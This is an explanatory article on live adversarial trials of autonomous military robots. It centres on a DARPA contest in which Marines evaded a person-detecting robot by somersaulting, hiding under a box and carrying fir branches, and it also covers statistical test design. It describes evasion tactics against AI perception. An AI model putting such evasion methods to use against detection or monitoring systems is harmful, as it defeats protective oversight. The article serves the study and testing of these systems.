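# Live adversarial trials of autonomous military robots

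## What a live adversarial trial is

A live adversarial trial is a field test in which people try to make a working system fail, under agreed rules and with a stated condition for winning. When the system is an autonomous military robot, soldiers or trained specialists usually target its perception. They try to approach it unseen, cause it to misidentify what is in front of it, or stop it from doing its job. The robot operates outdoors with its real software and sensors, and its opponents can change tactics between attempts.

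"Autonomous" covers a wide range of machines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing them in realistic conditions. It applies the word to systems, usually uncrewed, that have the authority to make decisions without human intervention. A sentry robot that patrols a fence and radios when it detects a person fits that definition, and so does a weapon that picks its own targets.

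Much of the public material on testing autonomous military robots consists of American manuals on how to run a test, and published results are scarcer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, has a program called SABER to attack the military's own AI before an enemy does. On the program's page, DARPA acknowledges that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

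### From a walking person to an alert

In a hypothetical example, a robot sentry is parked at a road junction and a person starts walking towards it from 200 metres away. The walker has to get past each stage of the robot's perception system, the sensors and software it uses to detect and classify what is around it.

The robot first takes in its surroundings through sensors. A colour camera records visible light, a thermal camera records heat, and a lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Sensors vary by robot. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists colour cameras and lidar for a ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras for a drone. Through a wide-angle camera, the walker might be a dozen pixels tall at 200 metres and well over a hundred at 20.

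Each image then goes to a detector, software that searches the image for patches resembling the things it has to find. For each such patch, the detector outputs a label, such as "person", and a confidence score, here a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can't be taken to mean that the label is right nine times in ten unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the designers set it at 0.5, a patch that scores 0.6 counts as a person and one that scores 0.4 is ignored. Many systems also require a detection in several images in a row, or agreement between two sensors, before they alert a human or the robot acts. An opponent can attack any of these stages by blocking the sensor's view, presenting a shape that scores low, or setting off so many alerts that people stop answering them.

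### What the threshold trades away

The detector can be wrong in two ways. A missed detection is a failure to report something that is present, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not. Moving the threshold reduces one at the cost of the other. Suppose that over one night the detector scores 1,000 objects, of which 20 are people and 980 are bushes, dogs, fence posts and shadows. Three settings might give these results:

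| Threshold | People reported | People missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 60% | 71% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 85% | 30% | 95.7% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 300 | 95% | 6% | 69.9% |

Recall, which military testers also call the probability of detection, is the share of the people present that the detector reported. Precision is the share of its alerts that were right. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right. It is the least useful of the three, because a detector that never raised an alert would score 98 per cent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example of a model that is almost perfectly accurate but useless because it always predicts no terrorist attack.

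Testers often plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the share of people detected on one axis and the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm on the other. In the example, the curve passes through 60 per cent detected at 0.5 per cent false alarms, 85 per cent at 4 per cent, and 95 per cent at 31 per cent. Changing the threshold only moves the robot along the curve. Raising the whole curve requires a better detector or sensor. The best point on the curve depends on the robot's job. Some false alarms are acceptable from a sentry that wakes a guard, but a false alarm from a weapon may kill a civilian.

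These figures are averages, which are misleading when somebody is trying to get through. A walker stays in view for minutes, so the detector has many chances, but the images are not independent. An outline that scores 0.1 in one image will probably score about 0.1 in the next, because it has changed little. Someone who has found such an outline may be able to walk the whole distance below the threshold. If the images were independent, a detector that reported people in 85 per cent of them would miss someone ten times running with a probability of 0.15 to the tenth power, about six in a billion.

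### How a detector learns, and what throws it off

Developers train a computer-vision model by gathering a large number of images, having people label what is in them, and running a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model whenever its output disagrees with the labels. No programmer writes down what a person looks like. A model may hold hundreds of millions of these numbers, and, as the Department of Defense points out in its AI guidebook, they generally have no straightforward interpretation. Nobody can tell from them what the detector will do with a person crawling under a blanket, so somebody has to test it.

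The detector's performance depends heavily on its training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the training images show people upright, in summer, at midday, then snow, dusk and rain ponchos are shifts, and the detector's scores can fall, or rise on the wrong objects, without any warning from the system. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing therefore requires an independent test dataset that testers withhold from the developers and that includes both new and familiar kinds of examples.

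An opponent changes the data on purpose and keeps using whatever works, whereas weather changes it by accident. The Department of Defense counts adversaries' responses among the causes of "drift", the decline in a model's performance as its surroundings change. DARPA distinguishes more sharply between natural shifts and deliberate manipulation. Much research has gone into making AI robust to natural shifts. Researchers demonstrated deliberate manipulation as early as 2014, but it has mostly been tested in simulation or in physical settings far more orderly than a battlefield.

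Fooling a deployed model is called evasion, a term with narrower and wider definitions. In the attack taxonomy of NIST (2025), the American standards institute, the attacker alters an input so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's output. The Department of Defense uses the word for any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into producing inaccurate results. Crawling under a blanket fits only the wider definition, because any human guard would notice it.

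### Benchmarks, field tests and red teams

A benchmark is a fixed set of recorded or scripted cases on which testers score a system, usually by its average. It costs little to run, anyone can repeat it, and it allows a fair comparison between two detectors. Its weakness is that the cases do not change. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance.

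In an engineering test, which the Pentagon calls a developmental test, the developer or the program checks a system against its specifications while the design can still change. American law, as published by GovInfo, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users".

A live adversarial trial can take place during developmental or operational testing. If the developer's engineers run the robot while soldiers sneak up on it, the trial has realistic opponents but not typical users, and it does not meet the legal definition of an operational test. An operational test may include an enemy who follows a script. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "adversarial testing" during development, with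 simulated enemy forces and AI, and separately recommends red teams that try to make robots fail after the military has fielded them. It also notes that, in both cases, the testers' assumptions about the adversary may not match the real one.

The red team is the group that plays the opponent in a test or exercise. WTOP (2026) reports that red teaming began in American military planning during the Cold War, when designated "enemy" teams challenged strategies and defences, and later spread to cybersecurity and AI safety. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Team Methodology* describes it as "authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes". "Adversary-based" means that the team takes on a particular opponent's goals, knowledge, skills and tools. The blue team defends. According to DARPA, the red team attacks it to show both what a successful attack does and what works against it.

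The term "red teaming" is also used more loosely. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* is for anyone in an organisation who has to solve problems and make decisions. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) had one chatbot question another chatbot and its human partner about hazards that a robot's plans might have left out. Both approaches challenge assumptions without putting a person in a field in front of a working robot.

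### Attacking a robot and operating one

Soldiers take part in many robot tests, usually on the robot's side. In a user trial, they operate the robot. The Department of Defense wants such testing to cover usability, response time, how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Its guidebook on autonomous systems adds situational awareness and clarity about who is in control. Because nobody in these trials tries to sneak past the robot, it can do well on every measure and still be easy to evade.

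A cyber penetration test also involves an attacker, but the target is the robot's computers and networks. University at Albany (2019) classes it as a form of security testing in its glossary of red-team terms, and NIST likewise leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported that the Pentagon, under its newer name, had issued a new manual specifically for cyber testing. Someone who walks up to a robot sentry unseen has not broken into its computer, and securing that computer would not have stopped them. The two kinds of testing can still overlap. DARPA told a prospective bidder that a team of offensive cyber specialists could compete for a place in SABER, since the final red team would combine several kinds of expertise.

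Training exercises are the hardest case to tell apart from trials, because both can look like one group of soldiers trying to beat another. They differ in purpose. *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction for teams that attack military networks, distinguishes two roles. The "tester" exploits weaknesses in a system that the military is acquiring, while the "aggressor" plays the enemy in an exercise at a tempo "geared to the training audience". The same reasoning applies to robots. If an aggressor beats the robot in the first ten minutes and ends the exercise, the participants lose the rest of the day's training, whereas in a trial that early defeat is the finding.

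### The parts of a trial

Six things define a particular trial:

- The system under test is the robot with its sensors, software and data supply, in the exact version that took the field.
- The red team is the people who try to defeat it, with whatever skills and equipment they bring.
- The access level is how much those people know about the system.
- The rules fix what the red team may do, where, for how long, and what would be unsafe.
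- The winning condition states in advance what counts as defeating the robot; in one trial, which Business Insider relates from a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre, US Marines had to touch the robot undetected.
- The record is the log of each attempt, with the sensor data and scores that show why it worked or failed.

The same result can mean opposite things at different access levels. With white-box access, the red team knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. With hidden-box access, which NIST calls black-box, the team knows little or nothing and can at most observe how the system responds. Gray-box access falls between the two. Few enemies will have white-box knowledge, but NIST explains that testing with it shows how a system holds up against the worst case. If a white-box team fails after a month, that is some evidence that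 the robot is robust, whereas a hidden-box team that fails in an afternoon may just have needed more time. DARPA plans to give its red teams different amounts of information to measure how much access level matters.

There are five main views on how much a trial of this kind is worth. Some people favour live opponents, because inventive people find failures that nobody thought to script. Supporters of planned coverage and simulation reply that a few clever attempts sample a tiny share of the conditions a robot will meet, and that testers should choose those conditions systematically. Those who favour specialist red teams argue that ordinary soldiers will miss the attacks a technically capable enemy would use. A fourth group prefers to learn from exercises and combat, where opponents pursue their own goals. Others hold that no trial, however well run, is enough to justify releasing an autonomous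 weapon.

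## The case for live opponents and the Marines who evaded a DARPA robot

The best-known example in favour of live opponents is a contest between eight US Marines and a DARPA robot. Philip Root, an Army officer who managed robotics programs at the agency, described it to Paul Scharre, who published the story in *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

### Six days of walking, then a contest

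DARPA was trying to build a system that could identify people in cluttered urban surroundings and warn a squad when someone approached. People are hard to detect. Root explains in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person walking looks different from a person standing, and a person with a weapon looks different again. The engineers needed examples, so a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days.

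On the seventh day the work became a game in which the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle and any Marine who touched it undetected would win. Root told Scharre that he wanted to see, "game on, what would happen".

All eight Marines won. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two more advanced under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for bystanders to hear. Another stripped a fir tree and walked in behind the branches. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, posted that passage of the book on Twitter, and HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reproduces Root's remark that the man's smile was about all you could see of him. The press accounts describe only these five Marines. The other three may have used the same methods, or they may have found less amusing ones that would be more useful to a real enemy.

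The Marines were not AI specialists, but they had spent six days providing the system's training data, so they knew which movements its examples contained. An enemy would have had to guess. None of the accounts mentions whether the Marines had also watched the robot's alerts during the week, which would have taught them more about the system.

### How the tricks could have worked

According to Scharre, the Marines evaded the robot because the engineers had trained its AI on people walking, and the Marines stopped walking. In doing so, they deliberately caused a distribution shift.

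Six days of recording can produce many images with little variety. Suppose the camera took ten images a second for six hours a day. The engineers would have about 1.3 million images, nearly all showing the same few people, upright and on foot, in the same place. Training teaches the model to rely on whatever distinguishes the labelled people from the rest of the picture, which here might be a tall, narrow outline with a head at the top and two legs swinging in turn. The model would have no examples from which to learn to recognise a person in any other position.

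During a somersault, the body folds into a shape about as wide as it is tall, and the head passes underneath the hips. At some point in each roll, the Marine may have looked enough like a standing person to score above the threshold. But if the robot needed detections in several consecutive images before it raised an alert, the Marine would have changed shape too quickly to trigger one.

A box hides the person inside it, so skill at recognising human shapes is of little use. A human guard would realise that someone was inside from the movement or the giggling. Software can use movement too. Press reports attribute the robot to a DARPA program called Squad X. Stone's *Knock, knock. Who's there?* reports Root's description of how that program's ground robots combined motion detection with infrared and still images, then showed the operator the evidence for a possible threat. If the robot in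 the traffic circle had all of this, the motion detector may have registered the box while the image classifier dismissed it. Root also said that the engineers had trained the system to give priority to doors and windows, so that it could find people as they came out. That training would be little help in detecting a Marine crossing an open traffic circle.

The man with the fir tree walked upright, so his pose was the closest of the three to the training data. The branches broke up his outline and covered his body with a texture that the detector had probably learned to ignore. Training images also contain background, and each unlabelled tree teaches the model to give foliage a low score. Designers could make the software flag any moving foliage, but it would then raise many false alarms on windy days.

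All of this is plausible, but nobody has published the evidence that would confirm it. A robot with a faulty sensor would also have missed all eight Marines. The simplest check would have been to have a ninth Marine walk up normally on the same day. If the robot had reported the ninth and missed the others, the tricks would explain the difference. The press accounts mention no such control.

They give no false-alarm rate either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers had set a high threshold to spare the squad constant alerts. With a lower threshold, the robot might have detected some of the Marines.

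### One witness, many retellings

The story has appeared in many places, but the details of the contest all come from Root by way of Scharre, so the articles don't independently confirm one another. Some details have also changed in the retelling. *The AI battlefield* (2023), an article in the magazine of Washington University in St. Louis, says the Marines somersaulted for 300 yards after a week of training. Business Insider credits the Marines with devising the game, whereas Root's own words suggest that the idea was his. Task & Purpose describes a Marine as standing behind a tree in one paragraph and holding one in another. None of these differences affects the result.

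Root is a good witness in most respects. He gave his name, he was in a position to know, and the story does not flatter his agency. But he told it some time after the event. Task & Purpose identifies him as deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office when he spoke to Scharre. According to his official biography, DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*, he joined that office's leadership in June 2019 and left in February 2022. People retelling an amusing story after a few years can leave out the less amusing parts, which here might include the robot detecting a Marine on a practice run.

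DARPA has partly confirmed the account. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the book "appears to reference" an experiment in the Squad X Core Technologies program, which tested an early prototype for detecting people as they approached a squad. The spokesperson had not read the book and neither confirmed nor disputed the score.

The system probably came from Squad X, a DARPA program that tried to give infantry on foot the kind of awareness of their surroundings that vehicle crews already had. Task & Purpose names Squad X as the source, and CNAS, the think tank where Scharre is director of studies, reposted that part of Hauptman's (2023) article. The program page, *Squad X Core Technologies*, also lists "autonomous threat detection" among its aims, which fits the contest. The attribution is not certain, because Root also ran a program called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy,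 whose title would also fit a detector for people in urban surroundings.

None of the accounts gives a date for the contest. Root joined DARPA in 2017, according to Federal Computer Week (2019), and BAE Systems (2020), a contractor, described Squad X Core Technologies as "now completed" in June 2020. If the contest was part of that program and Root was there in person, it took place between 2017 and June 2020.

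It is doubtful that the contest was part of the tests with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, that DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) announced in November 2018. Both lasted a week, counting the contest's six days of walking and one of evasion, but the tests belonged to a sister program, Squad X Experimentation, and the Marines in them were running missions with the robots' help. The terrain doesn't match either. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), which covers a later experiment at the same base, describes natural desert and mock city blocks, where a fir tree would be hard to find. Neither announcement mentions a contest. No technical report on the contest has surfaced, so outsiders cannot check the detector's scores, its sensors or the exact rules.

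### Brittleness

Scharre uses the story to illustrate a view he already held. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roth, 2017), an Army magazine interview, he called brittleness the fundamental problem with automation. A brittle system does well under the conditions its designers prepared it for and fails abruptly outside them.

Part of the danger is that people read too much into a good demonstration, a tendency Scharre describes as "mistaking performance for competence". A human guard who can spot someone walking across a road can also spot someone rolling across it, because both tasks draw on the same understanding of what a person is. A detector can succeed at the first and fail at the second, since each ability depends on the examples in its training. A week of flawless performance on walkers was therefore no reason to trust the robot to detect someone doing somersaults, though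 it would have been a good reason to trust a new human guard to do so.

Scharre made a related point about context in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov decided that the system was malfunctioning because he knew that such new technology often failed, and he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Neither reason came from the data on his screen. A guard who grows suspicious of a giggling box is likewise using knowledge beyond what is needed to recognise human shapes.

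The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that this may no longer hold for all AI. She suggested that large language models have a great deal of context, including some sense of what is at stake in a decision. Her objection has force, because a model that has learned about boxes, pranks and Marines from a vast range of material can draw on more than a detector trained on one squad for six days. Broad training should make gross failures of this kind rarer, and Scharre's description fits narrow detectors best.

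His other argument depends less on the state of the technology. He told Task & Purpose that the military operates in "an inherently adversarial environment", where people will always be able to adapt. He told 80,000 Hours that a military whose systems work well in testing still does not know what the enemy will do. This is a reason to include live opponents in tests, but it also limits what those tests can show, because a real enemy may behave differently from the Marines playing one.

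Scharre's lesson is about AI and war, but the case for live trials extends it to testing. If people who had no part in the design can find a serious failure in a day, testers should hire such people. Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, a Marine who advised Squad X, came close to this view in DARPA's 2019 article. He valued experiments because they let Marines find out what the technology can do "and, more specifically, what it can't do".

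### The average and the worst case

An enemy has no reason to behave like the average case in a benchmark, and a system's worst case can be far below its average. Suppose a hypothetical detector reports 99 per cent of the people who walk towards it and 5 per cent of those who approach under a box. In a test with 999 walkers and one person under a box, it will get an average of 999 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.05 = 989.06 cases right, a score of 98.9 per cent. The same detector will score 5 per cent against an opponent who knows about the box and uses it every time.

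If *p* is the share of people who use a box, the expected detection rate is 0.99(1 − *p*) + 0.05*p*, or 0.99 − 0.94*p*.

| Share of people who use a box | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the test set) | 98.9% |
| 10% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 52.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

The testers choose *p* when they collect their cases, but the enemy chooses it in the field. The same holds with fifty methods of approach instead of two. A benchmark weights the detection rate for each method by how often that method occurs in the test set, while a well-informed opponent picks the method with the lowest rate. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it, so the benchmark score will overstate how well the detector performs against such an opponent unless it detects every method equally well.

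The average can also mislead engineers about which changes are worth making. If they fixed the box problem completely, so that the detector reported 99 per cent of boxes too, the benchmark score would rise only from 98.9 to 99.0 per cent. Nobody would notice the improvement, because the score of a 1,000-case test varies by about 0.3 points by chance.

Choosing between products is even harder. A second detector might report 95 per cent of people who walk and 80 per cent of those who use the box. It would score 95.0 per cent on the benchmark, almost four points below the first, but would be sixteen times as likely to report an opponent who uses the box. This comparison assumes that the two detectors have similar false-alarm rates.

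Once testers know about the box, they should put more boxes in the benchmark and report the results for each evasion method separately. Anticipating such a method is harder. A list of test cases contains only what its compilers thought of, and people who have spent months making a system detect walkers may not think of somersaults. The Marines produced at least three kinds of evasion in a day.

Opponents looking for a way to beat a detector also have an advantage, because they need only one success. Suppose each new idea has a one in ten chance of working, independently of the others. A squad that tries 20 ideas has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. It can then use that idea repeatedly, and the detector's benchmark score will not change.

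The argument assumes that the enemy can find the weak point and exploit it in combat. Somersaulting for 300 metres is exhausting, and it is hard to do with a rifle or while watching for other threats. Scharre also acknowledges that a human observer would easily have seen through the Marines' tricks. The rules of the contest did not penalize the Marines for any of this, so the robot may have faced a harder test in the traffic circle than it ever would in war.

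Whether a human would notice what the robot misses depends on where the robot is working. In the 2019 experiment, Squad X robots scouted ahead of the squad and guarded its flanks, reporting to handheld devices that the Marines carried. The squad gains most from such a robot where no Marine is looking, so nobody there would notice the box. A fairer and probably more informative test might have required the Marines to carry their equipment and reach the robot within a time limit, with one human sentry on watch nearby.

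### An early prototype

One objection is that the robot was far from finished. DARPA's spokesperson called the experiment an early prototype test and described such setbacks as "the nature of high risk and actively managed programs". DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) supports this. It lists Squad X under applied research, with about $96 million over three fiscal years, and its plans for 2018 still included completing individual technologies such as the software for combining data from several sensors. A detector trained for six days on one squad walking will do badly on somersaults, and its makers could have predicted that without a contest.

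Scharre concedes much of this. He told Task & Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the result did not indicate what it could do in 2023. Futurism noted that DARPA might have improved the system since. Developers now train detectors on far larger and more varied collections of images, including people sitting, crouching and half hidden behind furniture. The score of eight out of eight came from testing one prototype on one day, and it does not prove that AI cannot recognise a person in disguise.

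However, even a mature robot will have a gap between its average and worst-case detection rates if it detects some evasion methods better than others. More data and engineering will raise the low detection rates that the developers know about. They may also raise some of the unknown ones, since a model trained on images of people in many poses will probably be better at detecting people in a new pose. But someone still has to try to defeat each finished product to find out whether it has a serious weakness.

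DARPA says its system improved. According to the spokesperson, the team demonstrated a detection ability in the next experiment that "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The statement includes no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and it is unclear whether anyone in that experiment was trying to get past the robot. A more challenging environment could mean more buildings, worse light or bigger crowds. The detector could handle all of these natural shifts and still miss a person who had chosen a disguise to fool it.

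Root described another experiment in *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Drones carrying AI tried to identify Marines in different surroundings and camouflage uniforms. Some of the uniforms worked well, though Root gave no figures. The Marines in his account wore standard camouflage rather than inventing ways to beat the drones, so the experiment was more a test of known conditions than a contest.

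Root valued the data most. He said a company that wanted to repeat the work would need Marine uniforms and access to the same places, and he argued that the Defense Department should own such recordings and supply them to industry for training. The same reasoning applies to a contest, since few companies would think to record a Marine disguised as a fir tree, whether for retraining a detector or as a held-out test.

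No finished version of the robot exists to settle the matter. In July 2019 DARPA expected the Army to take over development of the Squad X system built by Lockheed Martin, the program's main contractor for robots with cameras. Root later told AFCEA that no such handover was planned. The system had become a testbed for AI components, and he did not expect troops to use it in combat soon.

In any case, exposing an immature robot's flaws takes little time or money. The Marines were already on site after six days of recording, so the contest took only one more day and used a cardboard box and a fir tree. The engineers learned of the problem while they could still change the sensors, the training data and the threshold.

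## The case for planned coverage and simulation

The contest in the traffic circle exposed a serious weakness in a day, but it did not show how often the robot would fail in use or which conditions nobody had tried. Test statisticians care most about those two questions. In their view, a live opponent finds faults, but testers must set the conditions in advance to measure them.

### What eight successes measure

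Suppose the eight Marines made eight independent attempts, and the robot had the same probability *p* of detecting each one. It would miss all eight with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. If *p* were 10 per cent, this would happen about 43 per cent of the time, so eight misses do not prove that the robot never detects anyone. Statisticians usually report the largest *p* that still gives the observed result a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)⁸ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the detection rate.

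The attempts were probably not independent. Two Marines somersaulted and two went under the same box. If each pair counts as one attempt, there were six attempts, and the bound rises to 39 per cent. If the three Marines whose methods are unknown also copied the others, the contest tested only three methods, and the bound rises to 63 per cent.

Proving that a robot works takes many more attempts than proving that it has a weakness. A robot with a true detection rate of 90 per cent has a probability of 0.9 to the power *n* of detecting all *n* attempts. That probability first falls below 5 per cent at 29 attempts, so 29 detections in a row show a rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the robot misses once, the same conclusion requires 46 attempts.

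| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Attempts if the robot misses nobody | Attempts if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

At 20 minutes an attempt, the 299 attempts in the last row would take about 100 hours and cover only one set of conditions.

### Why an opponent's attempts are not a sample

The formula also assumes that testers draw the attempts at random from some population, such as all the approaches a sentry will face in a year. The Marines' attempts were not a random sample, because each man presumably chose a method he expected to work. The bound of 31 per cent therefore applies, at best, to attempts like theirs, and the detection rate for ordinary walkers remains unknown.

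A good result is just as hard to interpret. If a squad makes 29 attempts using three poor ideas and fails every time, the table gives a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, but a fourth idea might work on every attempt. Opponents also watch each other, so once one gets through, the rest will copy the method and the probability of detection will change during the trial.

An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires test cases to be representative as well as complete, with critical and normal situations included in proportion to how often they occur. No contest or other test against an enemy meets this requirement, because nobody knows how often an enemy will use a tactic such as somersaulting, and that frequency depends partly on whether the tactic works.

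Testers can partly solve this problem by separating invention from measurement. The opponents first spend a day finding methods that beat the robot. The testers then draw lots to decide who uses which method, when and from which direction, and mix in people who simply walk up. This gives each method its own detection rate with a meaningful bound. Testers still can't calculate an overall rate, because it would depend on how the enemy divides its attempts among the methods.

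### Choosing the conditions in advance

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics for choosing test runs so that each yields as much information as possible. A factor is anything the testers vary, such as lighting, and its levels are the settings they try, such as day and dusk.

Changing one factor at a time, the obvious way to test, can mislead badly. Suppose a detector reports 95 per cent of people who walk up by day, 90 per cent of those who crawl up by day, and 90 per cent of those who walk up at night. Testers would expect it to report about 85 per cent of people who crawl up at night. The true figure might be 20 per cent, because the detector can cope with an odd outline or poor contrast but not both. Statisticians call this an interaction, and testers can find it only by changing both factors in the same run.

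With more factors, the number of combinations grows quickly. A plan for the robot sentry at the road junction might use six.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | day, dusk, street lights, darkness | 4 |
| Weather | clear, rain, snow | 3 |
| Movement | walking, running, crouching, crawling, carrying a load | 5 |
| Background | road, grass, trees, buildings | 4 |
| Distance | 25, 50, 100, 200 metres | 4 |
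| Clothing | civilian clothes, uniform, rain poncho | 3 |

There are 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 combinations. At 20 minutes a run, trying each one once would take 40 days of testing around the clock.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that the plan include every small combination of levels. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, call such a plan a covering array. An array of strength *t* contains every combination of levels for any *t* factors. For *t* = 2, the sentry example has 219 pairs of levels to cover, from "crawling in rain" to "poncho at dusk", and each run covers 15 of them. Movement and distance alone have 5 × 4 = 20 pairings, and a run can include only one of those, so the plan needs at least 20 runs. Twenty runs take less than seven hours. If they were picked at random from the 2,880,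 they would miss about seven of those 20 pairings.

Covering every set of three levels takes more runs, at least 80 for the 1,105 sets. Testers therefore need some idea of how many conditions usually combine to cause a failure. Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, said in a course at an American air base that failures in ordinary software generally involve one to six conditions (*Assured Autonomy*, 2021). He cited a car camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that takes two conditions. He listed as an open research question whether the same range holds for autonomous systems. If a detector's failures often need seven or eight conditions at once, a plan that covers pairs will miss most of them.

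A covering array also gives less information about each failure than a traditional experimental design. Every run contains 15 pairs, so a missed detection in run 13 has 15 possible explanations, even if only pairs cause failures. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge the problem and suggest follow-up runs to narrow them down. A single run can also miss a problem by chance. If the detector misses half of the people who crawl in rain, one run in those conditions has an even chance of finding nothing wrong. A traditional design repeats each level many times in balanced numbers, so testers can estimate how much each factor changes the detection rate, but it needs more runs.

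The Department of Defense says operational tests of autonomous systems should draw on combinatorial testing, among other techniques, and DARPA's SABER program plans to run its own designed experiments. The department's manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature.

### Measuring what nobody has tried

Testers of conventional safety-critical software measure how much of the code their tests have run. Kuhn points out that this does not work for neural networks, where the code stays the same and the behaviour depends on the weights learned in training. NIST has concluded that measuring the inputs may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested enough.

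Coverage here is the share of possible combinations that a data set contains. Lanus and Freeman illustrate it with four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three yes-or-no features: hair, live birth, and whether the animal lives in woods or ocean. The features form 12 possible pairs of values, and the four animals supply 10 of them, so coverage is 83 per cent. The missing pairs are hair without live birth, which a platypus would supply, and ocean life without live birth, which a penguin would supply.

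The same count works for the six days of walking at DARPA. Suppose the recordings included daylight and dusk and all four distances, but only dry weather, walking, one background and one kind of clothing. They would contain 38 of the 219 pairs in the sentry example, or 17 per cent. Recording more images under the same conditions would not raise that figure. An engineer who saw it before the contest would have known that the detector had been trained on only a small part of the range of conditions it had to work in.

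There is some evidence that such gaps predict failures. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two data sets by the combinations that one contains and the other lacks. Kuhn's course describes their test, in which models had to detect aircraft in satellite images of California. The southern set had 21,151 images and the northern set 10,849. A model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did just as well on the southern images. Coverage explains the difference. About 12 per cent of the two-way combinations in the northern set were missing from the southern set, whereas only 2 per cent of those in the southern set were missing from the northern one.

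This is one comparison between two data sets, and Kuhn told his students that the link between coverage and accuracy needed much more study. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) adds support from tests on handwritten digits. Its models scored higher on test images whose combinations had all appeared in training than on images with new combinations. Recognizing digits, or aircraft seen from space, is very different from a sentry's work, and no one has published a comparable result for a military robot in the field.

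Coverage can also show how much remains untested after a long series of tests. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, from SoS-VO, an online community for security research, reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft left about 6 per cent of the two-way combinations untried. Tests of the settings for a widely used encryption standard had covered less than half. Neither number is a failure rate, since the untried combinations may all work.

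The basic measure records only whether a combination occurs, so one image of a person crawling in snow counts as much as ten thousand, although a model will hardly learn from one. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on data in which some combinations were far more common than others. The imbalance sometimes hurt performance and sometimes helped it, and adding more data did not always fix the harm. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a paper about aircraft, makes a similar criticism of an earlier combinatorial method, which reduced the number of scenarios without measuring how representatively they covered the space.

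### The factor that nobody listed

A test team could cover all 219 pairs in the sentry plan and report 100 per cent coverage without testing anyone disguised as a fir tree. Coverage is the share of listed combinations that the team has tested, and people write the list. Even running all 2,880 combinations would not test that disguise, because the list does not include it.

Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this limit, writing that the conditions that affect an AI system may not be known in advance and that developers often resist drawing boundaries around a system they hope will cope with anything. Part of the remedy is to find out which listed factors matter. Lanus and Freeman describe a procedure in which researchers repeatedly train a model from scratch, each time leaving one combination out of the training data, and measure how much worse it does on that combination. For aircraft in satellite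 images, terrain and time of day affected both precision and recall, season affected only recall, and maximum camera angle affected neither. The procedure can show which listed factors to drop, but it can't identify factors missing from the list.

Regulators face the same difficulty. According to the collision-avoidance paper, the European aviation regulator's approach to AI includes demonstrating full coverage of the operational design domain. That is demanding but sensible in civil aviation, where other aircraft are not looking for gaps in the declared domain, but a military robot's enemy has every reason to operate outside it.

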